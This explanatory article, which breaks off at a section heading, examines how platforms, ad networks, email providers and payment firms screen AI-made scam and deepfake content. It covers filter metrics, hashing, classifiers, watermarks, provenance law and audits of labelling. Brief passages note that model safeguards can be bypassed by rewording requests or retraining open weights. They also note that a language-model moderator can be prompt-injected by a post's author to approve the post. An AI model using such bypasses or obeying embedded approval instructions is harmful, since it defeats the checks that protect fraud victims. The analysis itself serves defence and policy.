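# How much harm is prevented by screening AI-generated content where it is distributed

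## What does it mean to screen AI outputs where they are distributed?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video and computer code on request, and some people use them to do harm, for example to defraud strangers or to make sexual images of people they know. Much of this output does little damage until it reaches someone else, usually through a service that another company runs, such as a social network, an advertising system or an email provider. Many of these companies already use software to inspect what passes through their services and block some of it. Screening AI outputs where they are distributed means relying on that inspection, as well as on the AI model's developer, to prevent harm.

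A *distribution chokepoint* is a service that much harmful material must pass through to reach people, and whose operator can inspect or block it. The company that runs one is a *gatekeeper*. Both words are older than generative AI. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, in *Gatekeepers* (1986), asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they could prevent but neither commit nor mainly profit from, such as an accountant who could prevent a client's fraud. Natasha Tusikov's book *Chokepoints* (2016) applied the word "chokepoint" to internet companies such as Google, eBay, GoDaddy and PayPal. Bannerman (2019), in a review of *Chokepoints*, counted those companies among the leading threats to social justice. Their power is a concern because a company that can block fraud can also block other things.

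### One advert, from the model to the money

A man reporters call Mark wanted to turn an inheritance from his grandfather into a house deposit. Promotions for an investment scheme appeared in his Google News feed, and he watched a deepfake video of the British television adventurer Ben Fogle trading. A deepfake is footage made or altered with AI to show a real person doing something they never did. Mark signed up with a platform called FX Admirals and lost at least £25,000.

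Stocks, Mannering and colleagues (2025) tell Mark's story in *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans*, part of the Scam Empire investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), Swedish Television and 30 other media partners. The investigation drew on 1.9 terabytes of leaked files from two groups of call centres, whose staff had persuaded at least 32,000 people to "invest" at least $275 million, or roughly $8,600 per person.

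Frauds of this type pass through about seven steps, and at each of them somebody is in a position to intervene.

1. Someone asks an image, voice or video model for a clip of a celebrity praising an investment. The company that develops or hosts the model can refuse, provided the request goes through its servers at all.
2. An affiliate marketer, who earns a commission on each victim, builds the promotion around the clip, often as a fake news article. Qurium (2025), a digital forensics group that worked on the leak, found that one call-centre network paid affiliates at least $11 million in twelve months. The site that hosts the article can take it down. The publishing platform Medium did so with articles about Fogle, after his lawyers wrote to it.
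3. The marketer opens an advertising account and buys space. The advertising network can check who is paying and inspect the advert before it runs.
4. The advert appears in people's feeds. The platform can remove it when its own software or a user's report picks it out.
5. The victim clicks. The preview seems to lead to a trusted site, according to the security company Bitdefender, but a chain of redirects carries the visitor to a fake article and then to a contact form. Web hosts, domain registrars and the makers of browsers can cut that path.
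6. A call centre rings the victim. About 7% of the people who signed up went on to become paying victims, by the network's own records. The phone companies that carry the calls could refuse the customer. The centres made millions of calls a year through five internet telephone providers, as Qurium's *Scam Empire* reports, and would not be in business without them, in the judgement of Qurium's *VoIP Providers serving the Scam Empire*.
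7. The victim pays. A bank, card network or cryptocurrency exchange can delay or refuse the transfer.

Callers worked hard on the last step, steering victims towards cryptocurrency and less strictly regulated payment firms, according to *Scam Empire*, the British consumer group Which?'s account of the same leak. According to an OCCRP newsletter, the fraudsters also relied on virtual account numbers, which let a payment processor open many sub-accounts under one master account at a bank. The South African newsroom amaBhungane says the trading platforms were under constant pressure to secure firms that would collect deposits for them.

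The AI model appears only in the first step. The later steps would look much the same if a human forger had made the clip, and most of the companies involved never learn how it was made. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a general version of this sequence, called the Misuse Chain. First, an actor needs certain capabilities, some from AI and some not. The misuse then causes harm, for example by exposing people to content. Afterwards, society can respond, for example by punishing the culprit. Screening at a chokepoint belongs mainly to the middle stage. It can also affect the first, because an account that looks authentic is one of the non-AI capabilities that a propagandist or fraudster needs.

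When an advertising system shows adverts only to selected users, as in the third and fourth steps, its operator may be the only party able to look at all of them before the victims do. That is why the legal team Fogle hired to trace the adverts could not find them, even though his own mother had fallen for them. Facebook took the fake articles down when Fogle's lawyers complained, but the articles soon came back.

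The European Commission has now taken up the same two steps. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in breach of the EU's Digital Services Act over scam adverts, including AI-made impersonations of public figures. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of such adverts had produced billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission suggests verifying advertisers, making bulk reporting easy, and passing warning signals to banks. Meta can still contest the findings, which it "firmly" rejected, in the words of an Associated Press report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

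### Who the gatekeepers are

Eight kinds of service account for most of the places where a company could stop harmful material or the fraud it contributes to. Each service's options depend on what its staff and software can inspect.

| Service | What the operator can inspect | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Social platforms | Posts, accounts, patterns of sharing | Remove or demote posts, suspend accounts |
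| Advertising networks | The advert, its link, the paying customer | Reject the advert, close the account |
| App stores | The app, its description, its developer | Refuse or delist the app |
| Search engines | Public web pages and the links between them | Demote or drop a result |
| Web hosts | Stored files, complaints about a customer | Take the site offline |
| Email providers | Message, link, attachment, sender | Reject the message or divert it to spam |
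| Phone networks | Calling number, volume of calls, text messages | Block the number or the customer |
| Payment firms | Payer, payee, amount, type of merchant | Delay or refuse payment, close the merchant's account |

The last two rows fit only a loose definition of "distribution". A bank never handles the fake video, but it belongs in the table because the money has to move before the victim loses it. App stores are a special case because they mostly carry tools, such as an app that undresses people in photographs, rather than the pictures those tools make. A messaging service with end-to-end encryption, where only sender and recipient can read a message, carries plenty of harmful material, but its operator can inspect little of the content.

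A service on the path is not necessarily a chokepoint. The classic study of this problem is *Click Trajectories* (2011), in which Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from email spam feeds over three months of 2010. They traced the addresses to the shops behind them and made more than 100 purchases to learn which banks took the money. Several links in the chain were concentrated in a few companies. One registrar had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names, and three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the advertised goods.

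Banks were harder for spammers to replace than registrars, although both look like good places to intervene on those figures alone. A spammer could buy a new domain name for under a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. A new merchant account at a bank took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly take such customers. When the researchers placed further orders over the next four months, many of the sellers were still using the same banks. Others had switched, but the researchers found only one bank they had not already seen, and three pharmacy programmes had moved to it. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that payment was the bottleneck.

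The banking figures describe the spam trade of 2010, before cryptocurrency gave fraudsters another way to collect payment. The test still works, though, and consists of counting the alternatives and asking how hard it is to switch to them. In Mark's case, a fraudster cannot easily replace a feed that hundreds of millions of people read. But the European Commission has complained about fake accounts that post scam adverts in high volume, often automatically, so a suspended account on that feed is probably easy to replace.

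### What safeguards in the model can reach

*Model-level safeguards* are measures that the developer or host of an AI model takes to stop it producing harmful output. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes two main kinds: training the model to refuse certain requests, and running separate filters over requests and replies. Users can sometimes get round both by rewording a request, even as verse. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machine without the filters. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, removing the filter meant deleting a few lines of code, as Anderljung and Hazell note. The trained refusals are part of the parameters, but further training can undo them with little loss of ability, and uncensored copies of popular models already circulate widely. A developer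 cannot recall an open-weight model after release. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Rescorla estimates that they have historically lagged the leading closed models by around six months to a year, though the newest are competitive on some tasks, and a fake endorsement can be made with an older model.

Better engineering might eventually reduce that practical weakness. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argued that even a model whose safeguards nobody could break could still be misused, because the model often doesn't receive the facts that make an output harmful.

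Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, the sending of messages that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that a document needs attention. Only the linked page or attached file is malicious, and the person who asks a model to write the email doesn't need to show it either one. To prevent phishing emails, a developer would have to stop the model from writing emails at all, including marketing emails. An email provider's scanner, by contrast, receives the message with its link and attachment, and can check the link's address against a list of known bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use the outputs.

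Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to disinformation. Research they cite found that true but misleading stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. They still see a role for companies that host models, because reviewing an account's hundreds of past requests is much easier than judging each one as it arrives, and the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some users. Nobody can monitor requests this way when the model runs on a user's own computer.

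Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions for content that is wrong however it is used, which a model can sensibly refuse to produce without further context. Their examples are AI-made child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. The essay originally included non-consensual intimate imagery (real or AI-made sexual images of a person, shared without that person's consent), but they withdrew this example after a reader objected. A model cannot tell whether the person pictured agreed, so its developer can prevent such images only by blocking all intimate imagery. Many developers accept this because refusing every nude is a much smaller loss than refusing every email. The case therefore follows the general rule, but with a different balance between blocking harmless content and allowing harmful content.

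With this correction, the argument shows that the model often lacks the decisive information, but not that the gatekeeper has it. A social platform cannot tell from an image whether the person depicted consented, just as the model could not tell from the request, but that person can find the image on the platform and complain. With the Fogle advert, the platform has the account, the payment details and the link, and it could ask Fogle whether the endorsement is real. However, the redirects hide where the link leads, and the bank, which has the payee's details, does not know about the advert. Rescorla agrees that attention must shift downstream, but warns that much malicious AI-made content cannot be reliably detected once it is in circulation.

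Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket rules in either direction do not help. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that training models to refuse is not useless. For each type of misuse, the remaining questions are who along the chain has the information to recognise it and how well they act on that information.

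### Measuring what a filter does

To define the terms needed to answer the second half of that question, suppose an advertising network receives 100,000 adverts in a day, including 1,000 scams, and runs an automatic filter over all of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam adverts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable adverts | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
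| Total | 1,790 | 98,210 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of unacceptable material that the filter catches (800 of 1,000, or 80%). *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct (800 of 1,790, or about 45%). The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable material that it wrongly flags (990 of 99,000, or 1%). Those 990 mistakes are 1% of the honest adverts but 55% of the flagged ones, so a company can make its filter sound careful or careless by choosing which figure to publish. If the network removes the 990 adverts instead of sending them to a human reviewer, the result is *over-removal*, the loss of material that breaks neither the law nor the service's rules.

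*Prevalence* is how common the violating material is. It depends on what is counted and on whether it is measured before or after filtering. In this example, scams make up 1% of adverts before filtering. If users would have seen the 100,000 adverts ten million times in total without the filter, and 300,000 of those views would have been of scams, prevalence is 3% of views. After filtering, 200 of the remaining 98,210 adverts are scams, or about 0.2%.

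None of these is a measure of harm. Recall counts adverts, not the people who see them, so 200 missed adverts could reach more people than the 800 that the filter stopped. It also doesn't record whether the 800 were removed before anyone clicked on them. For *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease*, the British consumer group Which? interviewed a victim, a former police officer, who saw a fake Keir Starmer on Facebook and later the same day a fake Martin Lewis promoting what appeared to be the same bonds. She lost £2,350, and might still have lost it if only one of the adverts had been removed.

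How much harm screening prevents therefore depends on four quantities, which roughly multiply together. The first is the share of the harm that passes through a given gatekeeper. Mark's promotions reached him through Google News, so a perfect filter at Facebook would not have stopped them. The second is the share of that harm which the filter catches, with each item weighted by the damage it would have done. The third is how early the platform acts, because an advert removed after a week has already had a week of viewers. The fourth is *displacement*, the extent to which blocked material or users move to another service, or the same advert returns to the same feed from a new account.

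## How do gatekeepers recognise harmful or AI-made material?

Suppose someone uploads the fake clip of Ben Fogle to an advertising network from a paying account, with a caption and a link. A typical screening system compares the file's fingerprint with lists of known material, scores the content with trained models, looks for marks left by AI tools and examines the account. It then compares the results with a threshold, and the network blocks the advert, removes it later, limits its reach, labels it or sends it to a human reviewer. Companies arrange these steps differently and publish few details about their systems.

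### "Made with AI" and "harmful" are different properties

The Fogle clip is both AI-made and used for fraud, but material can be one without the other. A furniture shop can generate the living room in an honest advert, and a fraudster can write a fake news article by hand. Most rules concern the harm rather than how the material was made. The US Take It Down Act, for example, covers real intimate images as well as AI-made ones.

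*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews the policies that 40 popular social platforms had published by June 2025. Just over two-thirds had explicit rules for AI-generated content. Most of those platforms extended their existing bans to it, asked users to disclose it, or both. The platforms without explicit rules relied on their general ones. A smaller number, mainly sites for creative work and for sharing knowledge, also covered matters such as ownership and payment. The study covers written policy, so it doesn't show what the platforms' software checks, and some rules will have changed since.

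Even a perfect detector of AI-made footage would therefore leave the advertising network with most of its work, because the network would still have to separate scam ads from furniture ads. Sometimes the picture itself contains no evidence of harm. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated image of a crowded street in a foreign city, with no violence and nobody identifiable, that becomes a threat when posted with the caption "I know your address".

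### Fingerprints of known files

In *hash matching*, a network compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of fingerprints from files already identified as harmful.

An exact fingerprint, such as the widely used SHA-256, is a number calculated from every byte of a file. Identical files always get the same number and different files practically never do, so a match almost certainly means the files are identical. However, saving a picture at a slightly lower quality gives it an entirely different number.

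Software calculates a perceptual fingerprint from what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar fingerprints. In a simplified version, the software shrinks each picture to a four-by-four grid of squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the picture's average and 0 for the rest. The distance between two pictures is the number of positions at which their fingerprints differ.

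| Picture | Fingerprint | Distance from the listed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as harmful | 1100 1100 0011 0011 | 0 |
| Same picture, saved at lower quality | 1100 1100 0011 0111 | 1 |
| Same picture, cropped | 1100 1110 0011 1001 | 3 |
| Different picture, similar layout | 1101 1000 0111 0010 | 4 |
| Unrelated picture | 0101 1010 1001 0110 | 8 |

If the network treats a distance of two or less as a match, it catches the low-quality copy and misses the cropped one. A threshold of three catches both. At four, the network also blocks an innocent picture that happens to have light and dark areas in similar places. Real fingerprints are longer, which makes it easier to distinguish copies from pictures that are similar by chance. PDQ, a perceptual fingerprint that Meta released for anyone to use, has 256 bits, and its documentation suggests treating two images as the same when they differ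 in no more than 31 bits. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 bits.

A newly generated image has no match under either method because nobody has yet found it and added it to a list. A fraudster can also generate a hundred versions of an image with different poses and backgrounds, and listing one may not catch the others. Hash matching lets a company repeat a decision someone has already made, so it can stop the same Fogle clip when a new account reposts it, but not when it first appears.

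### Classifiers and language models

For material that nobody has seen before, the network needs a *classifier*, a model trained to score how likely something is to belong to a category. Its developers collect thousands of examples that people have sorted into, say, scams and honest adverts, and adjust the model until its scores separate the two groups. A platform usually runs several classifiers, for categories such as nudity, violence and fraud. Each can flag a clip made a minute ago if it resembles the examples, but a fraud classifier may also flag an honest advert for an investment fund because it resembles a scam.

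Guan and colleagues say that many classifiers examine only the image and so miss harm that comes from combining it with words. A generated picture of a protest may be acceptable with an accurate caption but harmful with one that assigns it to a different event. The researchers' own detector scores the image and text together using CLIP, a model that converts both into comparable lists of numbers. In their test it nearly always ranked harmful pairs above harmless ones, but the test used existing image-text pairs in place of AI-made ones. They still consider detecting such misleading combinations an open problem.

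A company can give a large language model the written rule and a post, and ask whether the post breaks the rule and why, instead of training a classifier for each category. Gao and colleagues note growing interest in this method among researchers and platforms. When the rule changes, staff can rewrite a paragraph instead of labelling thousands of new examples. The model can also process the caption, picture and linked page together, and a human reviewer can check the reasons it gives.

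A language model costs more to run per item than a small classifier, so it makes sense to use it only where the classifier's result is uncertain. Unlike a simple classifier, a language model can be manipulated by a post's author, who can include instructions to approve the post. It also cannot determine whether Fogle agreed to the endorsement unless the advert, the link or the account reveals this.

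### Marks left by the generating tool

A *provenance signal* is a mark that the generating tool leaves in the file's metadata or as a hidden watermark to show that the content was made with AI. The network can check for one to learn whether a cooperating tool made or processed the file.

The main standard for metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A tool that follows the standard attaches a note to the file, called a Content Credential, recording where the file came from and how it was edited. The note includes a fingerprint of the content, and the company behind the tool signs the note with a secret key. A platform can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the note, and can recalculate the fingerprint to check whether the content has changed since. Camera makers and photo editors use the same standard, so a valid credential may show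 that a picture came from a camera rather than an AI tool.

The signature on a file's credentials is hard to forge, but anyone can remove the credentials entirely. Taking a screenshot, for example, creates a new file without them. Guan and colleagues point out that platforms also destroy credentials by accident when they re-encode uploads.

SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, puts the mark into the content instead. In images, it changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, but Google's detector can recognise the changes. OpenAI now embeds SynthID in its output too, and Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal. These marks survive a screenshot better than metadata does, but detectors can still miss them. EBU Spotlight (2026), published by the European Broadcasting Union, reviewed the public checking tools that appeared or spread that summer. The reviewers found that Google's tool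 failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image, and they report that Reuters caught Meta's checker missing some of Meta's own images after cropping.

Each company's checker also detects only that company's output. To find out whether any major generator made a clip, a platform has to run several checks and get permission from the companies that hold the detectors. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector avoids this by classifying videos as AI-made based on statistical traces that such videos often share, so it doesn't need a watermark. The reviewers had mixed results with the demonstration version.

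### How a text watermark works

A text watermark has to lie in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) explains the watermark the company was about to introduce in its Claude models. This watermark is a variant of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" fit, and the model normally picks between them at random. A watermark can instead use a secret key and the few preceding words to determine the pick. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a text's words match the key's picks more often than they would by chance.

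That evidence gets stronger as the number of word choices increases. In a simplified version with two equally good words at each point, ordinary text agrees with the key about half the time. Suppose a watermarked text still agrees 70% of the time after editing. With ten choices, that means seven agreements, and about 17% of ordinary texts would have at least as many. With a hundred choices, it means 70 agreements, which about one ordinary text in 25,000 would reach. The watermark is therefore weak in passages that leave little choice of words, such as exact facts and most computer code. A two-line phishing message is probably too short to test at all.

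Light editing will probably leave some of a text watermark in place, while a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, although six of the older ones may not apply them reliably when a user changes certain settings. According to the same page, a positive result does not prove authorship, because people use Claude to translate or summarise their own writing.

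A more basic obstacle for an email provider that wanted to use this watermark against phishing is that detection is in private preview. Anthropic has opened it to groups such as regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that must check marks on their own Claude output. It does not name email providers or social platforms that want to screen what other people send.

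Any of these marks, if valid, is good evidence that a particular tool handled the file. The absence of a mark is much less informative, because a person may have made the content, someone may have removed the mark, or the tool may never have added one. Fraudsters who use open-weight models can leave marking out, so honest users' files will probably carry marks more often than those of determined criminals, though careless offenders may still leave them in.

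A mark doesn't have to identify the user. Anthropic's carries no information about the person or the conversation. Guan and colleagues propose a mark that would identify the user. The image generator would hide a signed user identifier in each picture, and investigators would decode it only after a classifier had judged the picture and its caption harmful. The design treats AI origin and harmfulness separately, since AI origin alone triggers nothing. But it works only if the generator embeds the identifiers, and it creates a way to trace people who have done nothing wrong.

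### Faces and accounts

*Likeness detection* checks whether an upload shows a person who has registered with the platform. The software converts each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It treats two faces as a match if the distance between their lists is below a threshold, similar to the one used in perceptual hashing. Because it compares faces rather than whole pictures, it can match a newly made clip. YouTube offers this to creators who submit an identity document and a short video of their face. They can then review videos that seem to show them and ask for removal. Meta compares faces in adverts it already considers suspicious against the profile pictures of public figures.

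A match does not establish that the footage is fake. Fogle has been on television for more than two decades, and a genuine clip from one of his programmes would also match. Registration gives the platform a ready way to ask him whether the footage is real. The scheme does not protect people who have never heard of it, and those who join must trust the platform with a record of their face.

Account signals concern who is posting and how. An advertising network can see the age of the account, the country it connects from, how many adverts it submits per hour, and whether it shares a payment card or a device with accounts the network has already closed. It can also check the linked website's registration date. An email provider has similar information about a sender's address and past behaviour.

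These facts do not depend on how the clip was made, so a better video generator doesn't hide them. They can also reveal a campaign that would not be detectable from any single post, such as 50 accounts uploading variations of one advert within ten minutes. But a small shop buying its first advert also has a new account, a new website and no history.

### From signals to a decision

No single check settles the Fogle case, so the network has to combine them. One way is to start with how common scams are and update the odds with each signal. In the invented network described earlier, 1% of adverts were scams, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose now that:

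- a classifier score this high is 40 times as common among scams as among honest adverts, which makes the odds 40 to 99, or a probability of 29%;
- a match with a public figure's face is five times as common among scams, which raises the probability to 67%;
- an account this new is three times as common among scams, which raises it to 86%.

This calculation assumes that the signals are independent within each group of adverts. That assumption tends to fail, which is partly why developers often train another model to weigh the signals. Evidence that an advert is AI-made also doesn't necessarily make it more likely to be harmful. If AI marks were equally common in honest adverts and scams, finding one would multiply the odds by one, and the probability would stay at 86%.

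The network then needs a threshold for blocking. Let *p* be the probability that the advert is a scam, *H* the harm done if a scam runs, and *C* the harm done by blocking an honest advert. If the network can only block the advert or run it, blocking is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If a scam does nine times as much harm as a wrongful block, the network should block any advert with more than a 10% probability of being a scam. A 90% threshold would be right only if a wrongful block did nine times as much harm as a scam.

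Most companies have more than two options, and can match the action to their confidence. Suppose this network blocks automatically above 90% and sends anything between 40% and 90% to a person. The Fogle advert, at 86%, goes to a reviewer, who contacts Fogle's agent, learns that the endorsement is false and rejects the advert. The reviewer also adds the clip's fingerprint to the list, so hash matching can stop later identical uploads. A newly generated version would have to go through the whole process again.

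On a social platform, an operator can also demote a doubtful post, leaving it online but showing it to fewer people. Labelling a clip as AI-made differs from the other actions because the platform needs to know only that AI made it, so a provenance signal is enough. Removing the clip normally requires evidence that it breaks some other rule.

### The laws behind the marks

Provenance signals depend on cooperation from the companies that build AI tools. Laws in the European Union and California have required that cooperation since August 2026. The table gives the main dates.

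| Date | Where | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers of new generative AI systems must mark their output; those who use AI systems must label deepfakes and some texts |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Large providers must put hidden disclosures in AI-made images, video and audio |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | The marking duty extends to systems that were on the market before 2 August |
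| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms must detect and display provenance data |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of cameras and recorders must let users add provenance data |

The EU duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. Providers of AI systems must make the output detectable by machine, while "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use the systems, must label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes this division and confirms the August date. The later date for older systems is in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

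The accompanying code is voluntary. Its signatories agree to combine signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Around 190 organisations have signed the code, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic is watermarking text worldwide, not only in Europe, because it has no durable way to confine the marks to one region.

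The California Legislature (2025) postponed the start of the state's AI Transparency Act to match the EU timetable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) analysis gives the start date as 2 August, though the office of the senator who wrote the Act dates it a day early in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The Act's hidden disclosure must include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The Act does not cover text, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), so it would not help anyone recognise a phishing email.

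California rewrote parts of the Act within two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the changes that took effect on 30 September. The Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, and now covers any generative system open to the Californian public. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but their hidden marks must follow or work with recognised industry standards. In a statement printed by the Assembly committee, the bill's author had warned that developers might otherwise use marks that platforms had no duty to read, and had objected to visible labels because people may take unlabelled content to be authentic.

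A companion law, reproduced in full on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) page, sets out the platforms' own duties. From January, a large platform must detect provenance data in the content it distributes, show users whether the data identify the content as AI-made, and let them inspect the details. As far as is technically feasible, it must not knowingly strip system provenance data or signatures. The law requires no action on marks that do not work with widely adopted standards, so a platform could leave a company's private watermark unread. These rules are narrower than the description in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), which presents the new laws as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark".

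These provisions require a platform to display the information, but leave removal to other laws and the platform's own rules. Under this Act, a network could lawfully run a Fogle clip that has an intact credential, with a notice that AI made it, unless the face match, the account or the link gave the network a reason to stop it.

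## How much do the filters miss?

Calculating a filter's recall requires knowing how much it let through, and the large platforms' public records do not contain that number. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database, so the database lists only material on which a company acted. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, also found no way to filter it for labelling decisions by Instagram, TikTok, X or YouTube.

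Researchers estimate how much the filters miss by making or collecting test material whose origin they know, then counting how much of it a platform or detector recognises. Almost all of these tests measure whether the software recognises AI-made content, not harmful content, so their results are only a rough guide to how many frauds get through.

### Ordinary uploads

The simplest test is to post something made with a popular AI tool and see whether the platform labels it. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, did this in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share of images, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to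 label content from their own generators.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. On 21 September Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test with a wider range of tools. They asked ten generators for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools make only images or only videos, so this produced 17 files. They posted the files from an empty account, uploading only the eight videos to YouTube, and checked for labels 24 hours later.

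| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The September total was 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram's jump is too large to attribute to chance, but the two tests used different generators, so the jump does not measure only Instagram's improvement. The EU's marking duty for new AI systems also began between the tests, so more files may have carried marks.

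These are easy cases. A fraudster can choose a tool that adds no marks, or remove them, and Indicator calls labelling the output of well-known tools "relatively straightforward" by comparison. Deceptive material is probably labelled less often than these results suggest.

### Marks that platforms fail to read or show

A platform may fail to label an AI-generated file because the file contained no evidence the platform could easily use, because the platform did not read the evidence, or because it read the evidence and displayed nothing. Better detection research would help only in the first case.

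In the September test, 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal. The other two, an image and a video from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark. The tool-by-tool results of Rijsbosch and colleagues show that Luma's files account for five of the 23 unlabelled uploads. The other 18 carried a machine-readable signal. TikTok, for example, lists C2PA metadata (the signed Content Credentials) among its detection methods, but labelled neither of the two OpenAI files that contained it. YouTube did label the Luma video, possibly because it had introduced an internal detection system in May.

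The March results have a similar explanation. The IPTC is a standards body for news media, and many AI tools use its vocabulary to label their output as AI-generated. It worked out from Indicator's results which marks each platform seemed to be reading. Meta's generator put a plain tag in the image metadata. OpenAI and Google put the same declaration inside a Content Credential, but each used a different version of the C2PA standard.

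| Platform | Meta's tag | OpenAI's credential | Google's credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Read, at least for some images | Not read | Not read |
| LinkedIn | Not read | Read | Read |
| Pinterest | Read | Read | Not read |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the marks of two companies out of three, which would explain why both scored 67%. The scores are a poor measure of how well either platform can detect AI content that has no mark. If LinkedIn's software had read one more metadata field, it might have scored close to 100% without getting any better at detecting unmarked content.

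Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped to develop C2PA, told Indicator that platforms also sometimes use the data from a mark internally without displaying it. An audit that counts labels would record this as a miss, although the platform might still be using the mark to rank posts or review adverts. Where labels do exist, users may not see them. Among 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

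To check for a hidden watermark, a platform needs a detector from the generator's developer. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from thirteen companies with popular AI tools. Seven companies did not appear to have one, although California and the EU had just begun to require them. Of the six detectors they found, only one recognised every test image from its own company's generator. Indicator claims in its article's subtitle to have "fooled" the other five, so some of the images may have been altered first. A company could also give platforms better access than it gives the public.

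Marks disappear as content moves from one platform to another. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their September posts, where the platforms allowed it, and found that most of the original signals were gone. The main exceptions were the hidden marks that Google's and OpenAI's tools can detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own mark to the downloaded file. Someone who saves a labelled video from X and posts it elsewhere may therefore unintentionally remove many of the signals the next platform could use to identify it as AI-generated.

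### Deepfakes already in circulation

Controlled uploads test known files from known tools. To study what people actually encounter, Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms with 15 keywords linked to public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five linked to AI. They drew a random sample of 500 posts and had researchers examine each one for signs of generation or manipulation. Their definition of a deepfake follows the European Commission's guidelines and covers any realistic generated content that could falsely appear authentic, including a depiction of a flood that never happened.

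Of the 400 posts from the risk keywords, 43 were deepfakes by this definition, and 14 of those (33%) had an AI label. The researchers found fabricated war footage, many AI depictions of politicians, and fake segments hidden inside longer compilations. In the whole sample, the deepfakes whose views the researchers could count had a median of 160,000 views.

Even this 33% overstates what the automatic systems achieved, because it includes labels that creators added themselves. In the larger collection, creators had added about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms that showed who had applied them. The researchers may also have overlooked the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had coded as unclear or showing no signs of generation turned out to have an AI label. But a search finds only posts that are still online, so the count excludes any deepfakes that the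 platforms had already deleted. The sample of 43 deepfakes across four platforms is also too small to rank the platforms.

Labels were much more common on AI-made posts that the researchers had found through words such as "aigenerated". People who announce that they used AI are probably more willing to label a post and less likely to remove its marks, but their posts matter less to anyone worried about deception.

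### Meta's detector

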